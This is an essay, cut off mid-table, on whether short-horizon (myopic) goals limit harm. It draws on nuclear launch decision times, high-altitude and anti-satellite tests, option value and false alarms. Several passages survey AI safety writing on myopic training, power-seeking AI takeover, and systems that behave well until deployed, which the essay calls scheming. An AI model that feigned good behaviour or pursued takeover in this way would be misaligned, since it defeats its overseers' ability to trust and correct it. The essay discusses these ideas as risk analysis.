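# Short-Horizon Goals with Catastrophic Reach: Nuclear Launch, Pathogen Release and Myopic AI

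## What a short horizon and a long reach are

A goal has a short horizon when only the next hour, day or week counts towards it. Suppose a commander has a nuclear weapon and wants only to win by tonight. He may know that using it would cause fallout next month and ruin a harvest the year after, but neither affects whether he wins tonight. If firing the weapon is his best chance of winning by tonight, his goal gives him a reason to fire and no reason to hold back, even though the damage can last decades and cross borders.

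Philosophers have long written about people who care less about what comes later, and AI researchers have considered building AI with the same trait as a possible safety measure. Political scientists came to the subject late, and Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, found that their colleagues had paid little attention to how actors trade off present and future payoffs, beyond borrowing the standard discounting model from economics.

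The interest in AI with short-term goals comes from a hope that such machines might have no motive to take over the world, so people would have less to fear from them. *Why might General Intelligences have long term goals?*, a question posted on an online forum, illustrates the reasoning with an apple. Someone who wants to bite the apple in his hand right now needs no resources or strategy, but someone who wants to bite it in a trillion years has to secure everything he can get against rivals, nature and decay. The commander is an awkward case for that hope because his goal is also short-term, and he can still destroy a good part of the world before the day ends.

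### Separating the quantities

"Short-term" and "long-term" can refer to at least five quantities, and the commander has a different value for each. He takes minutes to give the order. An agent's *planning horizon* is how far ahead it predicts the results of its acts, whether or not it cares about them. The commander's could be years if he has read about fallout. An agent's *goal horizon* is the period over which outcomes count in its choices, with no weight given to anything later. The commander's ends at midnight. The other two quantities are how long the effects of the explosion last and how widely they spread, which together make up the *reach* of the act. A *myopic agent*, human or artificial, is one with a short goal horizon.

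An agent can plan far ahead but care only about the near future, and a brief act can have lasting effects. A consultant who will be paid on Friday for a thirty-year forecast plans decades ahead but may care only until Friday. Someone who plants an oak spends an afternoon on an act whose effects outlive them. Reach also varies independently. Carlsmith (2021) observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the harm from a bridge failure or plane crash stays contained, whereas an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread fast and become harder to contain as it spreads.

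Writers on AI often use one phrase for two of these quantities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts myopic training under the heading "limited planning horizon". In such training, developers ignore outcomes beyond a set time when they adjust the model. This limits what the training rewards but not necessarily what the finished model can foresee, so a system could come out of it able to forecast decades ahead but indifferent to everything after the next hour. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, limits both how far the agent foresees and how far ahead it cares about outcomes. His "short time horizon agent" keeps acting forever, but at every step it chooses using an internal model of the world that ends N steps later, so it neither predicts step N + 1 nor takes it into account. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes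 a myopic learner that maximises only its reward at the current step, leaving the human user responsible for avoiding long-term harm.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) make finer distinctions in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. Their *time horizon* is the future moment at which someone judges outcomes against an objective. Their *temporal scope* is the stretch of time over which the agent weighs results, and *temporal preference* is the degree to which the agent values an outcome differently depending on when it occurs. In these terms, a goal horizon is the length of the temporal scope, while the planning horizon is not one of the three concepts.

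Whether a full forecast could change an agent's mind depends on which is short, its planning horizon or its goal horizon. Someone who looks only one day ahead but cares about his grandchildren would have a new reason to hold fire if he saw the forecast. The commander would not, because the later outcomes don't matter to him.

### Indifference in numbers

Holtman writes an agent's goal as the expected sum of its rewards from a first step to a last one, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 applied once for every step of delay. Leave out the uncertainty and the discounting, start today and stop at day H, and the value of an act becomes

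V(act) = v(0) + v(1) + v(2) + … + v(H)

where v(t) is what the act brings on day t, by the agent's own lights. Day H + 1 does not appear. Two acts that bring the same up to day H get the same total, even if nothing follows one of them and a famine follows the other.

Suppose act A yields a reward of 10 today, while act B yields 11 today but causes a loss of 1,000 every day from day 91 on. An agent that ignores everything after day 90 compares 10 with 11 and picks B.

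One might expect the trouble to go away if the agent never stops counting. It doesn't, provided that the agent discounts steeply enough. Let each day weigh 10% less than the day before, which makes the discount factor 0.9. The whole endless loss then weighs

1,000 × (0.9⁹¹ + 0.9⁹² + …) = 1,000 × 0.9⁹¹ ÷ 0.1 ≈ 0.69

and B, at 10.31, still beats A.

| How the agent counts | Act A | Act B | Choice |
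|---|---|---|---|
| In full up to day 90, then not at all | 10 | 11 | B |
| For ever, discounting by 10% a day | 10 | 10.31 | B |
| In full up to day 365 | 10 | −274,989 | A |

The discounting agent switches to A if the loss rises to 1,500 a day. It also chooses A at the original loss if it divides by 1.1 for each day of delay, as a bank would with interest, because the loss then weighs 1.88. The agent that stops counting at day 90 doesn't switch, however large the daily loss.

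For an agent like Holtman's, the ninety-day window moves forward by a day each day. On day 1 it reaches day 91 and includes the first loss, so the agent would now give up to 1,000 to undo B. By then B's effects may be irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo them without using far more resources or time than B took.

An agent can pick B without being malicious or ignorant. A malicious agent wants the later loss and might take B even if B were worth only 9. The myopic agent takes B only because it is worth 1 more than A. It would switch to A if A were worth 12, and it would give up nothing to cause or prevent the later loss. An ignorant agent takes B because it doesn't know what happens on day 91, and telling it may be enough to change its choice.

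In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a human case much like this, in which a man cares equally about every part of the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. He has no false beliefs about time, and he knows that the later pain will be just as much his own. Proximus, the imaginary man in Parfit's *Rationality and Time* (1984), also knows the facts and thinks clearly, yet he postpones pains even though he foresees that the delay will make them worse.

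Parfit thought it irrational to draw the line of concern at twelve months, because the line is arbitrary. A pain in week 53 is no less painful than one in week 52. Followers of David Hume reply that a desire can't be rationally criticized unless it rests on a false belief. Hume himself extended this to preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Parfit imagines a person with that preference who has a Doomsday Machine, and objects that one theory of rationality in this tradition implies it would be rational to use it. This dispute has no bearing on what such a person can do, since the commander still has the weapon even if Parfit is right that his pattern of concern is irrational.

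A goal horizon sets a limit in time only. Parfit also describes a man whose concern is limited by distance, who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but will not help those a quarter of a mile further out. A goal can also leave people out wherever and whenever they live, as the commander's does. The people who die in the first second die well inside his horizon, but they don't count because "win by tonight" doesn't include their survival. Somebody who cared about every life until midnight would have a strong reason not to fire, but might see nothing wrong with an act whose first victims fall ill next week. So the short horizon explains the indifference to victims in some cases, and the content of the goal explains most of it in others.

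### The argument

The case against relying on short horizons has four premises:

1. A short-horizon goal gives no weight to effects that come after the horizon.
2. Some acts that an agent can finish within the horizon have vast and lasting effects.
3. Such an act sometimes serves the short-horizon goal best.
4. The agent sometimes has the means to carry out the act within its horizon.

Therefore a short horizon does not by itself bound the harm that an agent can do.

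The conclusion denies the general rule that a short horizon means limited harm. One kind of case is enough to establish that conclusion, so the premises only need to hold in some cases. But they must all hold in the same case. If agents had the means only when using them was pointless, every premise could be true and the rule might still hold.

Premise 1 is true by definition of any agent that chooses by the sum above, but which agents choose that way is an open question. Many people would also follow a rule, such as never using a certain weapon, that constrains them even if they give no thought to next year. Consequences inside the horizon can also deter an agent in place of the later harm, since a myopic agent gives full weight to the prospect of arrest this evening.

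People discount far less steeply than 10% a day in their choices about money. Researchers usually describe those choices with a hyperbolic curve, which gives a payoff t days away the weight 1/(1 + kt). Rios-Sialer and colleagues put k at about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the language models they measured. At the human rate, the loss on day 91 alone would weigh about 458 against B's extra 1, so A would win easily. *Utility Engineering* (2025) also reports a hyperbolic curve for OpenAI's GPT-4o, finds that such curves fit larger models more closely, and concludes that these models place considerable weight on the future.

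Those results make it unlikely that present models are strictly myopic by default, though the choices were hypothetical and the preference is not stable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the smaller sum could meet. Their main subject, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, picked the sum that would arrive too late about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options in the prompt. Of the thirty models compared, only frontier models chose coherently at least 95% of the time. Stating a deadline therefore does not by itself give a model a matching goal horizon.

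People are inconsistent in a different way because, as Parfit observes, they discount the near future at a greater rate than the distant one. Someone who in March prefers a larger reward in June to a smaller one in May may therefore prefer the smaller one by the end of April. A leader could likewise take the long view of next year's crisis but think only of the short term once it begins.

Premise 3 is the least obvious of the four. A catastrophic act doesn't help with most short-term goals, such as biting an apple, but it can help when the goal involves an opponent and a deadline. A commander who is losing at dusk and cares about nothing after midnight has no reason to save his reserves or his alliances for the next day. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) models this incentive formally, using agents that have to survive on a limited budget. The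 best policy can change from risk-seeking over a short horizon to risk-neutral or risk-averse as the horizon grows, because an agent with more time ahead of it loses more by running out of budget early. A person who cares about a longer period than the agent does would have to extend the agent's horizon by some number of steps before the safer action became the agent's best choice. The model is about budgets and includes no weapons, so it supports a tendency to gamble but doesn't show how often the best gamble would be a catastrophic one.

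A short horizon does offer some protection by limiting the means (premise 4). Holtman's agent never develops a new capability that would be useful only after its N steps, so it would not spend years building an arsenal. It would need a weapon that is already there, as the commander has, or a way to get one quickly.

None of this makes such acts likely, since an agent could always have a goal horizon of one hour and never find a catastrophic act both available and useful. Long horizons are not necessarily safer. Carlsmith regards systems that plan in pursuit of long-term objectives as the typical dangerous case, because they have time to gain power and a reason to accept temporary disadvantages, such as having to behave well until someone deploys them. By contrast, *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that a system that cares only about its reward within a training episode has no incentive to support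 a takeover whose benefits would come after the episode ends, and might even get reward by exposing one. Proposals such as *MONA* (2025) try to exploit advantages of this sort. Carlsmith thinks that myopia "might well help", but adds that a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time, and that how short a horizon must be to be safe depends on what the system can do within it.

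## How a brief act comes to have large and irreversible effects

According to Premise 2, some acts an agent can finish within its horizon have vast and lasting effects. A person can't put much effort into an act of a few minutes, so most of its effect must come from something else. This can happen in four ways: the act may release force that others built up beforehand, provoke reactions, start something that copies itself, or leave behind something that nature removes slowly.

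### Four mechanisms

A brief act can do great damage by releasing force that was stored up beforehand. A person can open a dam's floodgates by turning a wheel, but the water that drowns the valley took months of rain to collect, behind a wall that took years to build. The commander's weapon is also a store of force. Scientists and factories spent years preparing it, and he can release it in minutes. The size of the store limits the damage, since the flood ends when the reservoir is empty. People can reduce the damage beforehand by storing less or locking the gates, but once the gates are open they can do little except get out of the way.

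A false cry of "fire" in a crowded hall causes injuries by making people rush for the doors, just as a first strike may cause most of its deaths by provoking retaliation. Reactions stop when the people reacting run out of means, change their minds or agree on a limit. Nuclear testing followed this pattern. The United States hurriedly scheduled a large series of tests for 1962 because the Soviet Union had resumed testing after a three-year pause, and both countries exploded weapons at high altitude that year. They stopped testing in the atmosphere and in space after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

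Fires, computer worms and contagious diseases copy themselves. Suppose each burning tree ignites 0.9 others on average. One burning tree then leads to about ten burnt trees, including itself, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the average is 1.1, about 117 trees catch fire in the fiftieth round alone, and the number keeps rising. The same dropped match could start either fire. Growth stops when the fuel runs out or something such as rain or a firebreak brings the average below one.

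Other acts leave behind a fixed amount of something harmful, such as soot in the stratosphere, and the harm continues until natural processes or a clean-up remove it. If natural processes remove half of it each year, less than a tenth remains after four years, but if they remove only 5% a year, a tenth remains after 45 years. Where the harm each year depends on the amount still present, the total harm is proportional to the average time a particle stays.

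### Two tests in space

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above Johnston Island in the Pacific. The test, Starfish Prime, was meant to show what a nuclear explosion does at high altitude. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (Gombosi, Baker and colleagues, 2016) traces the military interest to Nicholas Christofilos of a US weapons laboratory, who proposed in 1957 to fill part of the Earth's magnetic field with electrons from a nuclear explosion to destroy incoming missiles. Three small explosions in 1958 showed that the field could hold such electrons, which formed belts lasting three weeks to a month.

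Starfish Prime was about 800 times as powerful as each of those. Radioactive fragments of the bomb gave off fast electrons, which spiralled along magnetic field lines and drifted eastward around the Earth. Within about 20 seconds, radiation overwhelmed a detector on Ariel-1, a British-American satellite 7,400 km from the island.

The electrons damaged the solar cells that powered satellites. Transit-4B, a US Navy navigation satellite, lost 17% of its solar power in the eight months between its launch and the explosion, and another 22% in the 20 days after the explosion. It stopped transmitting on 2 August. Ariel-1 followed on 5 August and the research satellite TRAAC on 14 August. The communications satellite Telstar-1, launched the day after the test, later failed because radiation had damaged its transistors. A planner who counted only the first week's damage would have included Ariel-1's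 first power fault, 104 hours after the explosion, but none of these failures.

Radiation in the belt fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Near the equator it stayed up to ten times as high as before the test for well over a year, and instruments could still detect the artificial belts in some regions after several years. Air removed the electrons closest to the Earth, while electromagnetic waves scattered those farther out. Electrons in between had to drift slowly into one of these zones before anything removed them. Three Soviet explosions that autumn added more electrons.

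The US Air Force had a satellite built in sixty days to measure the radiation from Starfish Prime, and its data showed a much slower decline than scientists had expected. The test is evidence that a brief act can have long-lasting effects, but it doesn't show that the planners had a short goal horizon, since they may have cared about later years but forecast them badly.

On 11 January 2007, China tested a ground-launched missile against Fengyun-1C, its own defunct weather satellite, and the collision left solid debris at an altitude of about 860 km. The missile reached the satellite within minutes, and the collision was almost instantaneous. Some of the force came from the motion of the satellite, which had a mass of about 960 kg and was travelling at over 7 km a second because a rocket had put it into orbit in 1999. The test succeeded as a weapons trial, and according to Space Force Intelligence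 (2025), a branch of the US military, China developed the missile into an operational weapon against satellites in low orbit.

*The Impact of Space Debris on Optical Astronomy* (2026) lists the test as the event that produced the most debris, with 3,549 pieces. By comparison, the satellite Iridium-33 broke into 659 pieces after an accidental collision in 2009.

How long such pieces stay up depends largely on altitude, because the thin air that slows them gets much thinner with height. *Modeling Orbital Decay of Low-Earth Orbit Satellites due to Atmospheric Drag* (2025) estimates that satellites last weeks to months at 200–400 km but years or decades at 600–1,000 km. An active Sun also brings the pieces down faster, because it heats the upper atmosphere and makes it expand. In *Deciphering Solar Cycle Influence on Long-Term Orbital Deterioration* (2024), the fastest-falling debris lost about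 2 metres of height an hour under a quiet Sun and 10 under a very active one.

Eighteen years after the 2007 test, Space Force Intelligence reported that more than 2,700 trackable pieces of its debris were still in orbit, and expected most of them to stay there for decades. Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) counted 2,920 remaining pieces from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests. If both figures are right, the 2007 test accounts for over nine-tenths of the total. Secure World Foundation (2026) counted 2,773 pieces, 5% fewer than the year before. Solar activity was high at the time, so the decline may slow as the Sun grows quieter.

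The lasting damage from the 2007 test is mainly a risk to other spacecraft. The International Space Station moved to avoid tracked objects 40 times between 1999 and 2025, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News*, though that count covers objects of every origin. A spacecraft disabled by debris can't dodge, and NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) warns that it could eventually collide with something else and create more debris. If each collision led to more than one further collision on average, collisions would create debris faster than atmospheric drag removed it. Specialists call this cascade the Kessler syndrome.

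These two tests show that an act that takes minutes can have effects that last for years or decades and reach far beyond the place where it happened. Neither caused a catastrophe, so evidence that such effects can also be vast has to come from nuclear war and pandemics.

### Degrees of irreversibility

In one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. A useful definition of irreversibility has to distinguish this kind of loss from one like the extinction of a species.

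*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects would fade if people stopped adding to them and how far people could undo them by trying. The Starfish belt faded by itself over several years, and nobody at the time could speed that up. The damaged satellites did not recover, but their owners could launch replacements. Both the belt and the 2007 debris count as irreversible when judged by the cost and delay of undoing them, even though neither is permanent.

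People mean more by "irreversible" than that something would be costly or slow to undo. Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. Sunstein adds that some losses are different in kind because nothing can replace what was lost. He doesn't mean that such things are infinitely valuable, and people do accept some risk of losing them. But a government that lets a species die out can't reverse the extinction by paying for a new park, however much it spends, and no payment can reverse a person's death.

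### The option value of waiting

Irreversibility matters most when an agent doesn't yet know whether it will regret the act. Arrow and Fisher analysed this problem for the natural environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* the same year. Suppose an owner can develop a tract of wild land now or later, and will learn next year how valuable the wild land is. Development is permanent, so developing today gives up the chance to use that information.

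For example, an agent that acts now might gain 10 immediately and then have equal chances of gaining another 20 or losing 40. If it waits, it gains nothing at first but learns which outcome would follow, and it acts only if that outcome is the gain.

| Choice | First period | Second period, good news | Second period, bad news | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 20 | −40 | 0 |
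| Wait, then decide | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The totals come from

act now: 10 + ½ × 20 + ½ × (−40) = 0

wait: 0 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10

An agent that counts only the first period will act, because acting yields 10 in that period and waiting yields 0, since anything it could gain by waiting comes later.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, measures how much of the value of waiting comes from learning. Suppose that the agent waits but has to settle its second-period choice without the news. Acting would then bring an expected loss of 10, so it would do nothing and get 0. With the news it gets 10. The difference is the *option value*:

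option value = E[max(act, don't act)] − max(E[act], E[don't act]) = 10 − 0 = 10

where E means the expected value in the second period. The result can never be negative, since an agent that receives news can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

The same example can show how the better choice depends on how hard the act is to undo. Suppose the agent can cancel the loss of 40 after bad news by giving up an amount c, up to 40. Acting now is then worth 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × c, or 20 − c/2. If c is 0, acting now is worth 20 and is better than waiting. The two choices are equal when c is 20, and waiting is better when c is higher.

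Waiting has no such advantage if the agent learns nothing from it. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as conditions for option value. If the news had only an even chance of arriving in time, waiting would be worth 5 instead of 10. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers a harder case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information. The agent can't learn by waiting, but it may be able to try something smaller first, as the United States did with its explosions of 1958. A small trial can still mislead, because the radiation belts from those explosions lasted only weeks.

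Waiting can also mean giving up too much. If the immediate benefit of acting now were 25 instead of 10, acting now would be worth 15 in total, while waiting would still be worth 10. Learning would also still be worth 10, but that would no longer be enough to make waiting the better choice. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, accordingly distinguishes the value of learning while one waits from the net value of waiting.

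Doing nothing doesn't always preserve options. Sunstein points to climate change, where greenhouse gases accumulate while governments wait for better evidence, and some of these gases stay in the air for centuries. Cutting emissions early may keep more choices open than waiting would. Similarly, a commander who believes that an enemy is about to destroy his missiles may think he must fire them now or lose the chance. Firing would still be irreversible, but his fear of losing the option explains why advice to wait may not persuade him.

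### Effects that grow and effects that fade

One objection is that every act has endless consequences. Holding a door for a stranger changes when the stranger crosses the road, which changes when a driver brakes, and so on. If even that act has unlimited reach, it may seem pointless to single out weapons.

But effects that never end can still add up to little. A harm that halves every year never quite disappears, but its total over all years is only twice the harm of the first year. A harm that grows by 10% a year has no such limit while the growth lasts. Nobody can say whether the distant effects of holding the door will be good or bad, so they give no particular reason to hold it or let it close. With a weapon or a spreading fire, people can often foresee that the effects will be harmful, even when they can't foresee how large the harm will be.

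The effects also depend on whether anyone can still intervene. Nobody could remove the electrons from the Starfish belt, but engineers could protect later satellites against them. Alouette-1, launched in September 1962, could tolerate a 40% loss of solar-cell performance and reportedly suffered no ill effects. Operators can also steer a working spacecraft away from debris they can track. They can't avoid most of the roughly 100 million millimetre-sized pieces that NASA estimates are in orbit, which are too small to track but can still end a mission.

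Growth shortens the time people have to intervene. A fire that doubles in size every ten minutes is 64 times as large after an hour. A crew that could have put it out at the start may by then only be able to evacuate the next village.

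## Why a nuclear launch is decided in minutes and cannot be recalled

Long-range missiles from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, and missiles from submarines near the coast might need only half that. To fire back before they land, the United States would have to detect and assess the attack, get a decision from the president and launch its own missiles within that time.

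This puts people with long goal horizons in much the same position as the commander. A president may care about the next century and still have only minutes to decide whether to launch. A leader who cared only about tonight could also order a launch, since the weapons and their crews are already in place.

### From detection to impact

American sources describe the launch sequence in the most detail. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and early-warning crews judge how likely the attack is to be real. If the threat looks serious, the president holds an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the country's most senior military officer and other commanders, who describe the attack and the possible responses. The president can choose a prepared plan or, if time allows, ask for another. The military confirms that the order is genuine and passes it to the launch crews.

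The times below come from the Congressional Research Service and from two groups that work to reduce nuclear dangers, Global Zero (2020) and NTI.

| Step | Published time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | about 1 minute after it | Global Zero |
| Warning crews report how confident they are | about 4 minutes after the launch | Global Zero |
| President takes in the information and decides | less than 10 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
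| Crews carry out the order | 2 minutes for land-based missiles, 12 for submarines | NTI |
| Missiles fly between Russia and the United States | around 30 minutes | Congressional Research Service |

No real attack has tested these estimates. An attack from nearby submarines would leave even less time. If the submarines' missiles take 15 minutes to arrive, the first report takes 4 minutes and launching land-based missiles takes 2, that leaves a total of 9 minutes for the conference, the briefing and the decision.

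Nobody can recall a ballistic missile because its rockets burn only for roughly the first four to seven minutes of flight. After that, the warhead coasts through space and falls on a path already fixed by its speed and gravity. Missiles used in test launches carry a device that can destroy them in flight, but armed missiles do not, because planners have feared that an enemy might learn to trigger it.

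According to NTI, new American presidents therefore learn at their first nuclear briefing that they can't cancel a launch order if the alarm turns out to be false. A president who discovered the mistake a minute after the launch could phone the other side to warn them, but the warheads would still arrive. Bomber crews, by contrast, can fly towards a target for hours and still turn back if they receive new orders.

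### Who may give the order

In the United States the president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, including first use. Advisers may argue against an order, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it. Officers must refuse an illegal order, though the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness".

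France also gives the decision to its president, and Britain to its prime minister. Russia's published doctrine assigns it to the president. China gives the authority to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. India and Pakistan each have a council under the prime minister, and Pakistan's includes the heads of the armed forces. North Korea's 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command and provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers that command.

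A council can slow a decision down, but only if its members have time to meet and are willing to contradict the person in the chair. It is hard to judge either from the formal rules. Leaders also worry that an attack might kill everyone who could give the order. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter for that case. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a few officers in a deep bunker could set off a semi-automatic retaliation if certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A launch may therefore depend on the judgement of people other than the leader.

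### Launch on warning

*Launch on warning* means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. American officials usually call their version "launch under attack". The case for it is that missile silos can't move, so an enemy who knows where they are could destroy the missiles inside. A leader who waits for the first explosion may have far fewer missiles left and damaged communications for ordering their launch. Strategists call this pressure "use them or lose them".

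Planners keep the option of launching before enemy warheads arrive mainly for deterrence, because an enemy has less reason to attack silos that may already be empty. Defenders of the option, whose case the Congressional Research Service sets out, add that a president can always choose to wait and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. They also argue that being able to respond either promptly or later strengthens deterrence.

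Submarines and bombers weaken the case for launching silo missiles within minutes. Submarines at sea might survive an attack, and bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis, so a president could still retaliate hours later. Reuters' *Nuclear strategists call for bold move* (2017) reported that some strategists want to scrap the silo missiles to eliminate the pressure to launch quickly.

William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, raised another objection in a 1979 memorandum that the National Security Archive later published. He argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the American missiles was under way. He added that those missiles, if launched, would hit empty Soviet silos. In that case, a prompt launch would save the missiles from destruction but use them on targets of little value.

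Congress later asked for a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues found that some people feared the United States would launch on a false warning, while others worried about the pressure it would face if an adversary did use nuclear weapons.

Countries differ in how much they rely on launching quickly. The Soviet Union invested in early warning, but it structured its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. China may be moving towards faster launch. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports an American assessment that China is adopting an "early warning counterstrike" strategy, which resembles launch on warning. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four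 minutes.

### Arsenals after New START

Only a minority of nuclear weapons are ready to fire within minutes. Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including those awaiting dismantlement. About 9,745 were available for use, and 4,012 of these were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Militaries kept between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, under a fifth of the total and more than half of those deployed, on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all of these belonged to Russia and the United States, with smaller numbers in France and Britain.

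The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose by roughly 130 in a year. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that publishes these estimates, says in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the total will probably start to rise in the coming years. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, though it still stores most of them away from their missiles.

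New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also required the two sides to notify each other when they moved weapons, and NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reported that they exchanged more than 25,000 notices in 15 years. Each side also inspected the other's bases until Russia suspended its part in the inspections after invading Ukraine. An officer who has been told that a missile will move is less likely to mistake the movement for preparations to attack, though the treaty did not take missiles off alert.

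President Trump rejected an extension and called for a new and better treaty. Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. The two sides reached no new agreement in that time. In August the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits and that the two sides were not discussing the matter.

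Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since the expiry. They repeated the 1985 declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Xi also proposed a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). The joint statement set no timetable and committed nobody to reductions (Mint, *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*).

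### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a full-scale Soviet strike. The alarm was unusually convincing because it showed the pattern of an attack meant to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and operators had reason to think it was more than a local fault (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard.

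NORAD concluded that the alarm was false because satellites and radars had detected no launches. It did so about eight minutes after the missiles appeared on the display, according to another National Security Archive collection. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had somehow entered the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

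The best-known story about this alarm comes from Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defense. According to Gates, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the story to November 1979. But Gates heard it second-hand, and the hour and the larger number fit the alarm of the following June at least as well. Even if the story is true, it may not describe the night Gates linked it to.

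The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs it from declassified documents, which don't always agree. At 2:25 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two incoming missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started their engines at 2:27. A minute later, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. The crews shut down the engines, but the displays then showed missiles again, 2,020 at one command centre and 200 at another.

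Everyone on duty reportedly believed by then that the data were wrong. Officers still convened a conference at 2:39 and raised it to a higher level ten minutes later. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific at 2:51. The alert lasted 33 minutes, until 2:58, which is longer than a missile from Russia would have needed to arrive. Investigators blamed a faulty chip costing less than 50 cents, which had put the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. The chip caused another alarm on 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce the first, and some bomber crews started their engines again.

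On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in command of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when Soviet satellites reported one American missile and then four more (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Tension was high at the time, with the United States about to place new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Within minutes, Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual (Physics Today, *Nuclear false alarm*). Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust.

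Petrov, whom people often credit with saving the world, had no power to launch anything. His job was to report to superiors, who would have informed the political leadership. Some analysts believe that leaders with only a couple of minutes to respond would have retaliated. Others reply that several more people would have had to believe the warning, and that Soviet plans did not require a launch before the first explosion. The surviving records can't fully settle the dispute, because it is about what others would have done if Petrov had reported differently.

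On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews saw a rocket rise off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its early path resembled that of a submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the crews. After tracking the rocket for several minutes, Russian officers could see that it would not land in Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some writers consider this the closest call since the Cold War. Sceptics doubt that he came near a decision, because a single rocket in a calm year did not resemble a surprise attack.

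### How much an alarm proves

The calm year matters because the same alarm can be weak evidence on one day and strong evidence on another. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm in 1,000 days and detects 99% of real attacks. Let p be the chance of an attack that day before the alarm sounds. The chance that the alarm is true is then

P(attack, given alarm) = 0.99p ÷ [0.99p + 0.001(1 − p)]

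On a quiet day p might be 1 in 100,000, and the formula gives about 1%. In a crisis that has raised p to 1 in 100, it gives about 91%.

In 100,000 quiet days there would be about 100 false alarms and one attack. In 100,000 days as dangerous as the crisis day there would be 1,000 attacks, and equally reliable equipment would detect 990 of them and give only 99 false alarms.

Now add a second sensor with the same error rates, such as a radar that checks a satellite's report.

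| Evidence | Chance of attack, quiet day | Chance of attack, crisis day |
|---|---|---|
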